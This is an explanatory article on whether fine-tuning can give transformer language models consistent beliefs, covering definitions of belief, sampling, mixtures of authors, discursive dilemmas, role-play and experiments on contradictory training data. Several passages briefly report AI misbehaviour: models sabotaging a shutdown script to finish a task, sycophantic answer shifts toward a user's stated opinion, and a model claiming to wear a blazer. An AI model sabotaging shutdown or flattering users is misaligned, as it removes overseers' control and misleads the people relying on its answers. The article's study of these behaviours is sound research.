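# Can fine-tuning give a transformer language model consistent beliefs?

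## What it means for a language model to hold a belief or contradict itself

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Nearly all current ones, including the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, use a design called the transformer. Two users who ask the same model whether a claim is true can get opposite answers, since each conversation normally starts without any record of the others. Developers can train a model further to try to remove such conflicts. Whether they succeed depends on the training and on how one defines belief and contradiction.

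### How a model produces an answer

A transformer language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and uses it to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate an answer, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it draws a stop token.

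Suppose a model is asked a yes-or-no question and gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3. It will then answer "no" in about three runs out of ten, even though nothing in the model has changed between runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero the program always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks unlikely tokens more often.

Between its input and output, a transformer has only long lists of numbers. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) points out that nobody gives a transformer an explicit inventory with an entry for "contradiction". The model also has no list of beliefs to print out and check, so researchers have to infer what it believes from what it does or from patterns in those numbers.

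Training sets the model's weights, the (often billions of) adjustable numbers that turn input into output. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs the network over a huge corpus and adjusts the weights so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller set of examples, preferences or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer writes or collects a set $D$ of prompts $x$ with desired answers $y$, and looks for weights $\theta$ that make those answers likely:

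$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

In preference fine-tuning, people rate or compare the model's outputs, the developer trains a second model (the reward model) to predict their ratings, and the weights then move toward outputs that score well. Reinforcement fine-tuning in the wider sense accepts any reward, for instance a program that checks whether a piece of arithmetic came out right. Here the model produces its own answers $\hat y$, and the goal is a high expected reward:

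$$\max_\theta \sum_{x\in D} \mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\text{reward}(x,\hat y)\right]$$

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that every term in either of these two sums concerns one prompt and one output. Such a pointwise objective can penalize a wrong answer, but it has no term for the relation between answers to different prompts. Pres and colleagues allow that consistency might still emerge as a by-product if the training data cover enough cases. The instruction and preference training that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant, called "ordinary fine-tuning" from here on, is mostly pointwise.

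### A working definition of belief

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), a paper about giving a model an external memory of its own answers, proposes defining belief by behaviour alone. A system appears to believe a statement if its answers are consistent with that statement and with its other beliefs. A model that believes eagles are birds should therefore give the same answer to "Are eagles birds?" and "Is an eagle a type of bird?", and should also answer correctly about what follows, such as that eagles lay eggs and have feathers. A usable working definition also includes actions, so that a model believes a statement to the extent that its answers and actions across many prompts fit that statement.

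In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) based their tests on criteria by the philosophers Newen and Starzak. An entity with beliefs should be sensitive to new information, categorise new beliefs as it forms them, and show some logical consistency, all of which come in degrees. Hase and colleagues also required, for example, that a model edited to accept "a viper is a vertebrate" should come to accept "a viper has a brain", which follows from it, without changing its answer on whether vipers are venomous.

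Their measurements show why one test is not enough. Models that accepted the first statement of such a pair got the entailed statement right 85.6% of the time. But logic also runs backwards: a model that denies the viper a brain ought to deny that it is a vertebrate, and the models followed that rule in only 16.5% of the cases where it applied. (These were models of about 100 million parameters, tiny by present standards, so the figures are history.)

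Belief can also vary in strength. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) defines this strength, or credence, using token probabilities. When a model is asked "Is it the case that p?", its credence in p is the total probability of all assenting answers divided by the total probability of all assenting or dissenting answers. If "yes" has probability 0.6, "no" has 0.2, and evasions have the remaining 0.2, the model's credence in p is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The definition doesn't force the credences in p and not-p to add up to one, so whether they do has to be tested.

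Describing current models as having beliefs works quite well, at least on narrow questions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three fields: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments with an unknown result. They asked for 16 different outputs on each case, including probability estimates and decisions. From some of these outputs they inferred a single number between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models did much worse. But each case concerned one yes-or-no fact, and the prompt contained the relevant information. A model could do well on this test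 and still have no settled position on a matter where its training texts conflict.

### Are these really beliefs?

Hofweber and colleagues state the main doubt about whether pretrained language models have beliefs. Beliefs are supposed to be true, so a false belief is defective in a way that a false imagining is not. A pretrained model's internal states are judged by whether they help predict text, and a false representation that predicts the text well is not defective by that standard. So even if those states represent the world, they are not beliefs, just as tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife but are not beliefs about it.

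They think that fine-tuning can change this, because human raters may reward truthful answers and so make tracking truth part of the internal states' function. But they note that raters reward answers they believe are true, whether or not they are. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) ties belief to behaviour and argues that a bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot. He thinks the word "belief" fits better as that system becomes more sophisticated, but still needs caveats when applied to a simple chatbot.

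One can leave all this open and still study contradiction, because a contradiction is a relation between outputs. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" cannot both be true, whatever sort of state produced them. The philosophical dispute bears on the verdict one passes afterwards. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, a pretrained model that contradicts itself has broken no norm, since it learned from incoherent text and its task was to model that text, while a model fine-tuned for truthfulness has fallen short of a norm that applies to it. The count of contradictions comes out the same either way. (Whether a pure text predictor has any single viewpoint to be faithful to is a further argument.)

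### Where contradictions appear

Two outputs can clash in quite different places, and a test built for one of them can easily miss the others.

- Repeated runs of one prompt. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked "Who are you? Describe yourself." twenty times. GPT-4.1 took the same position every time; a copy fine-tuned on insecure program code split into five incompatible identities.
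- Paraphrases. A model says yes to "Are eagles birds?" and no to "Is an eagle a type of bird?" *Hallucination-R1* (2026) deals with failures of this type, where the original wording gets a correct answer and an equivalent wording does not.
- A statement and its negation. Asked to name a city in France, a model says Paris; asked to name a city that is not in France, it says Paris again. Repeats like this are common in both open and commercial models, according to *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026).
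- A statement and what it entails. The model that Kassner and colleagues used said that a swallow is not a fish, and also that a swallow has gills. Reminded of its first answer, it got the second right.
- One long text. An early paragraph has "Zully donated her kidney" and a later one "Zully never donated her kidney", a pair that *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) gives as an example.
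- A conversation under pressure. In experiments by Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, some models first rejected the claim that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, then accepted it after the user argued that friends ought to trust each other.
- Different personas. Speaking as a physician, a model calls a remedy worthless; speaking as a wellness coach, it recommends the remedy.
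- What a model says about itself and what it does. A model states that it would refuse a certain request, and complies when the request arrives.

Some conflicts are less clear-cut than the one about Zully's kidney. Graham and colleagues call two responses incompatible if no single agent could sincerely endorse both. This includes conflicting advice and values as well as conflicting facts. The definition also covers a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. Both halves of "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true at once, so the sentence is not a logical contradiction, but nobody can sensibly assert it.

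A model's answers can vary without the model contradicting itself. Graham and colleagues identify two causes, ambiguity and indifference. In one well-known experiment, models sabotaged a script that was going to shut them down before they had finished their task. Most of the resistance went away once the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority over the task, so what looked like self-preservation was probably an unclear instruction being interpreted differently on different runs. Indifference may explain another experiment, in which models had to choose which nation's citizens to save and their choices varied. When later researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o took it in every comparison. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) warn of a third cause in *Consistency in Language Models*: sampling at a high temperature makes a model produce tokens it would normally avoid, and so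 may inflate the measured inconsistency.

Changing an answer within a conversation can be correct, because sensitivity to new information is one of the criteria for belief. Sokol and colleagues therefore used only challenges that carried no evidence about the claim at issue, such as appeals to friendship or general scepticism about what a model can know. A related failure is sycophancy, in which a model shifts its answer toward what the user appears to believe. It may be invisible in a single conversation, because each answer looks reasonable by itself. It shows up when someone asks the same question twice and changes only the opinion they reveal.

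Contradictions between personas are harder to judge. An actor who says "the Earth is flat" on stage has not asserted it, and neither has a pupil who reads it aloud from a worksheet. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, found that most of the models they tested make this distinction when judging other speakers. The models accepted "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" far more readily when the speaker was reading the first half aloud. So the conflicting answers from the physician and the wellness coach need not mean that the model contradicted itself if the user asked for a performance. They do if the model slipped into each role unprompted and offered both answers as advice. We can ask a human actor offstage what they believe, but it is unclear which of a language model's voices, if any, is the offstage one.

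A belief might belong to the model (one set of weights), to an instance (those weights plus a particular text so far), or to a persona. Smolin and Wilder measured part of this distinction by having two models reason about a case several times and drawing several probability estimates after each stretch of reasoning. Which stretch of reasoning preceded an estimate accounted for about half of the variation. Separate runs of one model can therefore differ systematically, and some contradictions between runs look more like disagreement between instances than like noise. This hardly matters to a user who needs one answer, but it matters a good deal to whether a model has a viewpoint, in the sense of beliefs that fit together and stay the same across prompts, styles and roles.

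An action is neither true nor false, but it can make a model's self-description false or fail to fit a belief the model has stated. Smolin and Wilder give the example of a model that puts an event at 60% and then declines a bet on it at 2:1 odds. The bet wins two points or loses one, so taking it raises the expected score whenever the event's probability exceeds one third. A cautious bettor might still decline, so one refusal is weak evidence of inconsistency. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that move through simple grid worlds described in text. The agents' reports and internal states often reflected their situation more reliably than their moves did. Some failures of action therefore happen even though the agent has the relevant belief.

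### Consistency and accuracy

Kassner and colleagues measure the two separately. Accuracy compares answers with the facts. Consistency compares answers with each other, by means of rules such as "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". A rule applies when the model accepts its condition, and the model violates it by rejecting the conclusion:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{\text{rules violated}}{\text{rules that apply}}$$

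We can ask a model four questions about a swallow: is it a bird, is it a fish, does it have wings, and does it have gills? Five rules connect the answers. A bird has wings, has no gills and is not a fish; a fish has gills and is not a bird. Four imaginary models might answer as follows.

| | Consistent | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly right** | Bird, not a fish, wings, no gills. 4 of 4 right; 0 of 3 rules violated. | Bird, not a fish, wings, gills. 3 of 4 right; 1 of 3 rules violated. |
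| **Mostly wrong** | Fish, not a bird, gills, no wings. 0 of 4 right; 0 of 2 rules violated. | Bird and also fish, gills, no wings. 1 of 4 right; 4 of 5 rules violated. |

The model at the bottom left has a perfect consistency score and is wrong about everything. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports a pretrained model that comes close to this. The test presented the two mutually exclusive options of a survey question to the model separately, and counted the response as stable if the model marked exactly one as true. On one dataset, the model was highly stable and mostly inaccurate about the preferences it was supposed to predict.

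Ordinary benchmarks are misleading in the top right, because they score each question separately. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that high accuracy per question is no reason to trust a model in law or medicine if it gives opposite answers to equivalent wordings of a question.

Consistency and accuracy tend to go together. In one of Hase and colleagues' datasets, models gave matching answers to 92% of paraphrase pairs when their original answer was correct, and to 61% when it was wrong. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning sign of error. Agreement is weaker evidence of truth, because a model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood will also repeat it in every wording. True statements never conflict, so a model that was right about everything could not contradict itself, but removing every contradiction from a model's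 answers can still leave them false.

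## Why predicting text does not produce a single viewpoint

*GPT-3, belief, and consistency* (skybrian, 2020), a pseudonymous post published that August on the forum LessWrong, suggests that asking what GPT-3 believes is easier and more fruitful than debating how much it understands. GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model at the time, was a plain text predictor, without the fine-tuning that chat assistants get today. Asking what it believes is like asking what a library believes, and the answer seems to be nothing, or else everything. A library can hold two books that contradict each other because it only stores them.

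Unlike a library, GPT-3 has to produce one particular continuation. Where text on the internet is consistent, as it is for the words of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", GPT-3 will be consistent too. If two equally popular versions of the poem began the same way and then diverged, skybrian expected GPT-3 to pick between them at random. If school science and flat-earth rants are written in different styles, the style of the prompt should determine whether GPT-3 describes the earth as round or flat.

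Giving different answers to the same question may be acceptable in fiction, but not in a reference work. When Wikipedia's contributors find conflicting claims, they research them, argue about them, or record that there is no consensus. Readers don't expect the site to show one version of an article 40% of the time and another 60% of the time, or to choose the version based on the style of the question.

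The post contains no experiments, and one commenter objected that nobody should hold strong views on whether GPT-3 behaves this way without testing it. But we can still infer a good deal by asking what a perfect text predictor would do.

### What a perfect predictor does with a disagreement

Pretraining scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Suppose that 60% of the authors who reach a certain question answer yes and 40% answer no, and that nothing earlier in the text tells them apart. A model that gives "yes" the probability $q$ then earns an average score of

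$$0.6\log q + 0.4\log(1-q)$$

which is highest at $q = 0.6$. A model that settled on "yes" with 99% confidence would do much worse, with an average loss (the score with its sign reversed, in natural logarithms) of 1.85 instead of 0.67. So the objective penalizes the model for settling the dispute, and it does so even if "yes" is the right answer.

With many kinds of author, the same reasoning gives a weighted average, or mixture:

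$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_a p(a\mid x)\,p(y\mid a,x)$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is a possible continuation, and $a$ runs over the kinds of author. The first factor is the probability, given the text so far, that its author is of kind $a$. The second is the probability that such an author would continue with $y$. The formula describes the model's behaviour and does not imply that the network has a separate part for each kind of author. *R$^2$A* (2026), a paper on giving models personas, writes a model's output in the same form, with personas in place of authors, and adds the same caution.

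The first factor is where style comes in. Say that 5% of the texts about the shape of the earth are rants, and that a certain turn of phrase is 50 times likelier in a rant than elsewhere. Before the phrase appears, the odds that the text is a rant are 5 to 95. Bayes' rule multiplies them by 50:

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times 50 \approx 2.63, \qquad \frac{2.63}{1+2.63}\approx 0.72$$

One phrase moved the probability of a rant from 5% to about 72%. A second, independent phrase of the same strength would raise it to 99%. A user's stated opinion can shift the model's predictions in the same way, which is one possible source of sycophancy.

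The formula represents each author's beliefs but no beliefs of the model's own. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, concludes that if a corpus was written by people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition. It represents beliefs only for the individual authors it models in a given context.

### Which part of the system is responsible

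The argument combines four things, and a developer who wanted a consistent model could change some of them more easily than others.

A model trained to predict text reproduces conflicting views because its training data contains them. The training objective preserves the disagreement by rewarding the model for matching how often each view appears. If every author in the corpus held the same consistent views, a perfect predictor would reproduce those views. From this, skybrian concluded that people should resolve inconsistencies in text before feeding it to the model.

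The sampler, the program that draws tokens from the model's probabilities, produces answers in those proportions, so different runs can give different answers. In the 60/40 case, two independent samples contradict each other with probability $2\times 0.6\times 0.4 = 0.48$. At temperature zero the program always picks "yes", so repeated runs of that exact prompt agree. But a differently worded prompt can lead the model to give more weight to other authors, which may make "no" the most probable answer.

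The transformer architecture contributes least. Its attention mechanism relates each token to earlier ones, and skybrian credited this with letting GPT-3 choose by context, but a toy experiment by Andreas shows that older networks can do this too. The training data was an imaginary encyclopedia with three kinds of author: one believed a set of statements A, another believed a set B, and the third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had one author but did not identify them. The network was an LSTM, a design older than the transformer that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Of the articles it then generated, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. Although the articles contradicted one another, most were consistent with the beliefs of one coherent author.

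The argument shows only that training a transformer to predict text from a corpus with conflicting views does not reward it for settling on one. The transformer may still be able to represent a settled view, and a different objective or corpus could reward it for doing so.

### Agreement within a text, disagreement across texts

The encyclopedia result follows from the mixture formula. Suppose the same yes-or-no question comes up twice, and write $r_a$ for the probability that an author of kind $a$ answers yes. If it comes up in two separate texts, sampling amounts to drawing a new author each time. If it comes up twice in one text, the first answer becomes part of $x$, and the weights $p(a\mid x)$ shift toward authors who would have given that answer. Assuming that an author's own two answers are independent, the chances of a contradiction are

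$$\text{separate texts: } 2\bar r(1-\bar r) \qquad\qquad \text{same text: } \sum_a p(a\mid x)\,2r_a(1-r_a)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of $r_a$ over the authors. The first number exceeds the second by twice the variance of $r_a$, so it can never be the smaller one, and the gap grows as the authors become more divided.

A perfect predictor of text contradicts itself within a text as often as individual authors contradict themselves, and across texts as often as different authors contradict each other. Suppose 60% of authors favor one answer to a question, 40% favor the opposite answer, and each author always gives the answer they favor. Two of the predictor's answers then have a 48% chance of contradicting each other if they come from different texts, and no chance if they come from the same text. If every author instead gives the other answer one time in ten, the figures are about 49%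 and 18%.

Real models sometimes contradict themselves within a single text. Andreas quotes a passage by a version of GPT-3 in which the narrator's mother always made her grilled cheese when she was a child, yet the narrator never ate it before her mother died. No coherent author would write that, so the contradiction is a prediction error. But a flat-earth answer after a flat-earth prompt is a good prediction, so making the model better at predicting text would not remove it.

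The difference between consistency within one text and consistency across texts matters in practice for chat assistants. Each new conversation is a new text, so the model can no longer use earlier answers to narrow down the author.

### Contradictory answers from consistent authors

So far every contradiction has come from authors who contradict each other on a single question. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, describe a less obvious source. They borrow it from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' opinions. Take three authors who write about a drug, each of them consistent:

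| | The drug lowers blood pressure ($p$) | If it lowers blood pressure, it prevents strokes ($p\rightarrow q$) | The drug prevents strokes ($q$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | yes | yes | yes |
| Second author | yes | no | no |
| Third author | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

Most authors accept that the drug lowers blood pressure, most accept that if it lowers blood pressure it prevents strokes, and most deny that it prevents strokes. No single author holds all three views, which are inconsistent. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. It requires at least three connected statements, since $p$ and not-$p$ cannot both have majority support.

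A perfect predictor trained on equal amounts of text from the three authors would give "yes" a probability of 2/3 on the first question, 2/3 on the second and 1/3 on the third. These probabilities are coherent, because a careful person who thought that exactly one author was right, and had no idea which, would assign the same ones. But if someone asks the three questions in separate conversations and the program picks the more likely answer each time, it always answers "yes, yes, no", which is contradictory.

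Temperature zero, which stops a model from contradicting itself on one repeated prompt, therefore makes this contradiction certain. Sampling at random in separate conversations does better, but 13 of every 27 sets of answers are still inconsistent, counting an "if" statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Sampling in a single conversation gives no contradiction, because each answer rules out the authors who would not have given it. If the first answer is "no", for instance, only the third author is left.

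To test whether models combine opinions in this way, Betz and Richardson trained 120 small transformers from scratch, each on 101,000 texts by a different simulated society of 5, 15 or 25 authors. The texts were in an artificial language that can only express an ordering, for instance who is taller than whom among 200 tennis players. Every author had a consistent ranking of some of the players. They measured a model's degree of belief in "player 1 is taller than player 2" as the probability it gave to "taller" when that word was blanked out.

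These degrees of belief came close to the share of authors who agreed with the statement, provided that most authors had an expressible view on it. Some models violated as many as one in five of the constraints that link three comparisons. Models whose authors' combined votes broke more constraints tended to break more themselves, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson infer, "for lack of an alternative explanation", that the vote-like averaging caused the incoherence. A correlation of that size leaves most of the variation between models unexplained, however, and they say themselves that they do not know how far the result carries over to models trained on natural language. (They also found that further training on a model's own texts made it more coherent.)

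The paper's measure of incoherence is also stricter than probability theory. For three statements that cannot all be true, it counts a violation when the degrees of belief in the two least-believed statements add up to more than 1. The paper's example is 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. Probability theory allows these values. They follow if exactly one statement is false, with probability 0.5 that it is the first, 0.3 that it is the second and 0.2 that it is the third. Some of the counted violations may therefore be ordinary uncertainty. A model that affirmed every statement it found more probable than not would affirm all three only in cases the measure counts as violations, so the violation rate of one in five is an upper limit on contradictions of this form.

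The mixture's probabilities are coherent only while the context stays fixed, and the wording of a question is part of the context. In the flat-earth example, the probability of "the earth is round" stays at 95% when the question is worded neutrally, but the probability of "the earth is flat" rises to 72% when the question is written in the ranters' style. Hofweber and colleagues make the general point that if the training text is incoherent enough, a pretrained model's credences in a statement and in its negation can both be above 50%.

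### Are people any different?

Commenters under the 2020 post replied that people are in the same position. One argued that most people never notice their own contradictions, and that people shown a contradiction in a cherished belief will deny it and rationalize. On this view, GPT-3's beliefs are, if anything, more belief-like than ours.

skybrian had already granted that everyone compartmentalizes, and answered that people do also notice. They ask whether a date is in the American or the European format, or whether they heard correctly, and jokes would not work if nobody noticed absurdity. GPT-3 might ask such a question too, but perhaps only when it was imitating a style in which people ask them.

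The commenters are right that contradictions alone can't disqualify GPT-3 from having beliefs, because everyone's beliefs contain some. But this comparison with people doesn't show that predicting text produces a single viewpoint. People learn from the world, as Hofweber and colleagues point out, and the world contains no contradictions. Even when a person's evidence conflicts, it is all evidence about a single state of affairs, whereas a pretrained model learns from text that contradicts itself.

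A more serious reply is that large models seem to have combined information from their sources. Much of their training text (log files, research papers, industry reports) describes the same world, and a network that has learned how that world works can predict all of this text better than one that has memorized each document separately. That seems right, and it is consistent with the mixture formula, because anything the authors have in common only has to be learned once.

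A model that predicts text well learns which people are likely to hold which beliefs. Andreas gave GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, it wrote that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, and added that this is incorrect. GPT-3 had learned both the correct physics and the layman's mistake. If the layman had written the text, the mistake would have been the better prediction.

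Newer models contradict themselves less. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) reports that coherence rises somewhat with model size, though an early Claude model was an exception. Smolin and Wilder find that the most capable models give outwardly incompatible responses much less often. These models have usually been fine-tuned extensively, so text prediction alone can't be assumed to explain the improvement. It may still explain part of it, since the fine-tuned Mistral models in the 2024 tests did only about as well as the pretrained ones.

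*LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* grants that a language model contains many implicit models of the world that are good enough to answer questions with, but describes them as "a bunch of fragments". People also use many models. A biologist, for example, thinks about a hormone using rules of thumb about hormones rather than chemistry. The essay argues that having a coherent picture partly means knowing which model applies when, whereas language models switch between theirs the way an improvising actor switches characters.

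### Playing roles

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops the comparison with acting by separating the simulator, which is the pretrained model plus the sampler, from the characters it can produce. In this account, a character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none, "not even simulated versions", and there is no true voice underneath. Users who goad a chatbot into making threats have therefore brought out a different character rather than exposed a real one.

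On this account, a language model keeps a distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far, without ever selecting one, whereas an actor in a scripted play knows the part in advance. Each new line narrows the distribution. This is the same mixture of authors as before, with $p(a\mid x)$ as the distribution over characters.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and then answers yes-or-no questions about it. A chatbot told to think of an object fixes on nothing, and generates each answer so as to fit the earlier ones. If the guesser gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names one that fits. If the guesser then has that last reply generated again, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start. (*Demystifying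 the oracle* (2026) turns the game into a web application for teaching students this point.)

A footnote in the 2023 paper mentions an easy remedy: let the model write the object down in a hidden monologue. Many current models write out hidden reasoning before they answer. This lets a model commit itself for the length of one conversation, because the commitment is now part of the text, but a new conversation starts without that text. The effect within a conversation also fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that estimates drawn after the same stretch of reasoning resemble each other.

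Role-play explains the contradictions, because two conflicting answers can come from different characters rather than from one speaker changing its mind. That explanation does not help a user who wants to know whether a drug works. Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to the model before any reinforcement fine-tuning, which leaves open whether fine-tuning can produce a character stable enough to have a viewpoint.

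Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on a blog of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that fine-tuning largely does produce a single viewpoint. They say pretraining teaches the network to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They are wary of ascribing beliefs to the network but ascribe them freely to the Assistant, as one might to a character in a novel. In terms of the formula, fine-tuning moves most of the weight onto one kind of author and changes what that author thinks. A viewpoint could then exist without belonging to the network as a whole.

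Examples from Marks and colleagues show that the refinement is incomplete. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as if it were human. Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer. The researchers attribute these slips to human characters from pretraining, which the network still draws on when it simulates the Assistant. They are unsure how complete their account is. Some outputs don't seem to come from any character. A commenter on the essay about fragments entered 2,000 pound signs and asked ChatGPT's model how many there were. The model answered that there were ten in the word "Thanksgiving".

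### Whether a model ought to be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues hold that a contradiction breaks a norm in a model fine-tuned for truthfulness, but not in one that has only been pretrained. They call the pretrained model arational because, as with a toaster, no standard of coherence applies to it. A person with contradictory beliefs is instead irrational, because they fall short of a standard that does apply to them. Pretraining on text chosen for its truth might also bring a model under the norm, but pretraining on text that merely happens to be true would not.

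The argument for coherent degrees of belief, or credences, relies on a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. It uses the Brier score, which measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between each credence and the truth, counted as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. If a model has a credence of 0.8 in a statement and also 0.8 in its negation, its score is $0.2^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.68$. A model with 0.5 in each has a better score of $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, whichever statement is true. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better whatever the facts are. Anything that aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to be coherent. However, the credences of 0.5 don't indicate which statement is true.

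A standard can apply to a model even if training doesn't make the model meet it. If the raters in preference fine-tuning disagree as the authors did, the discursive dilemma can recur. Suppose three raters hold the views in the table about the drug, and the developer rewards whichever answer most of them approve. The model then earns the highest reward by saying that the drug lowers blood pressure, that if it lowers blood pressure it prevents strokes, and that it does not prevent strokes.

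Hofweber and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which is how to interpret a model's contradictions. A chat model is trained both to model its corpus and to speak truthfully. These aims conflict because a faithful model of the corpus would be incoherent, while a truthful speaker would not. When a chat model contradicts itself, it may have failed to speak truthfully or succeeded in modeling the corpus, and we can't determine which from its answers alone. Separating the two explanations requires pretraining a model from scratch on text whose coherence the experimenter controls.

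## What a model learns when its training texts disagree

A perfect text predictor gives each side of a disagreement a probability equal to its share of the training text, regardless of which side is right. Real networks make errors, and these might favor one side. Researchers can test this by training a model on text in which they control how often each side appears, then checking whether the model gives one side more probability than its share.

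### Right and wrong solutions in equal numbers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Every problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one in the same format. For instance, the correct solution to "simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x" ends in 2x + 15, and a wrong one might end in 2x + 11.

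In one version of the corpus, the errors were random, so each problem had its own unrelated mistake. In another, one false rule produced all the wrong solutions to problems of the same type. For example, a false rule for multiplying out brackets turned a(b + c) into ab + c, so 3(2x + 5) became 6x + 5.

To score a model on a problem, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error-making program could have written (12 on average for random errors) and computed the correct solution's share of the total probability:

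$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}$$

A model that only reproduces frequencies gives half of the probability to the correct solution and half to all the wrong ones together, so it scores 50% no matter how many wrong solutions are possible. The actual scores were as follows.

| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule | One false rule, solutions of equal length |
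|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

When the wrong solutions contained random errors, the largest model gave the correct solutions nine points more probability than their frequency in training. The smaller models showed no such preference, but their low scores don't mean they preferred errors, because the score also penalizes small models for giving some probability to wrong solutions that never occurred in training. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters scored only 64.1% even though its training text contained no errors, while one with 86 million scored 99.7%. On a second corpus, which did not pair right and wrong solutions to the same problem, models with 12 million or more parameters preferred correct solutions, and the preference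 reached 59.4% at 86 million.

When the false solutions all followed one rule, no model preferred the correct ones. The scores were slightly below 50%, which Krestnikov attributes to the solutions' lengths. A solution's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so shorter solutions tend to be more probable, and the false ones were 0.58 tokens shorter on average. Among problems whose solutions all had the same length, the scores were closer to 50%.

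The contrast probably arises because the correct solutions all follow from a few rules, so learning to predict some of them helps with the rest, whereas a network can only memorize random errors one by one. If the errors follow a consistent false rule, the network can learn that rule about as easily as a true one and then predict both kinds of solution equally well. A perfect predictor would score 50% in either case, so the extra nine points are a prediction error, which the training objective slightly penalizes. This error reflects which solutions were easier for the network to learn.

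### Why comparing pairs overstates the preference

Experiments on contradictory training data have usually compared the correct answer with a single wrong one. Suppose a question has ten possible wrong answers, and a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. This model is as likely to be wrong as right. But the correct answer is ten times as probable as any single wrong answer, so the model gets a perfect score on a test of which of two answers is more probable. If the score is instead the correct answer's share of the two probabilities combined, the model gets 50/55, or 91%.

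Krestnikov's models show the same inflation. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution beat the wrong solution from the training text on 87.4% of problems and held 77.6% of their combined probability. Its share was only 59.0% when all possible wrong solutions were included.

The first version of Krestnikov's own paper used pairwise comparisons to argue that models favor answers that are easier to compress, meaning those that follow from a shorter description. Its main evidence was a corpus in which each wrong solution followed one of several false rules, picked at random. Going from one false rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%, but the correct solutions' share of the total probability stayed at 48%. The score rose because the models split the rest between two wrong answers, not because a more complicated falsehood was easier to reject.

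Another experiment lengthened a single false rule by adding constants that the model had to store. This also raised the correct solution's score against the single wrong one, but not its share against all the wrong ones. The current version therefore withdraws the claim that the preference for correct answers grows with the complexity of the false system. It also withdraws the claims that consistent errors push the correct answer below chance and that the preference exists at every model size.

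### Errors that a model can predict

Krestnikov's later experiments suggest that the key factor is whether the model can predict the error from the problem. The experiments used models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, and the corpus used one of them. In one condition, that answer was chosen at random. In another, it depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, a pattern that a model can learn.

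On new problems, the share of correct answers was 54 to 57% when the choice was random and 43 to 45% when the choice followed the learnable pattern. The share was 48 to 49% when the pattern depended on two or three digits, which made it harder to learn.

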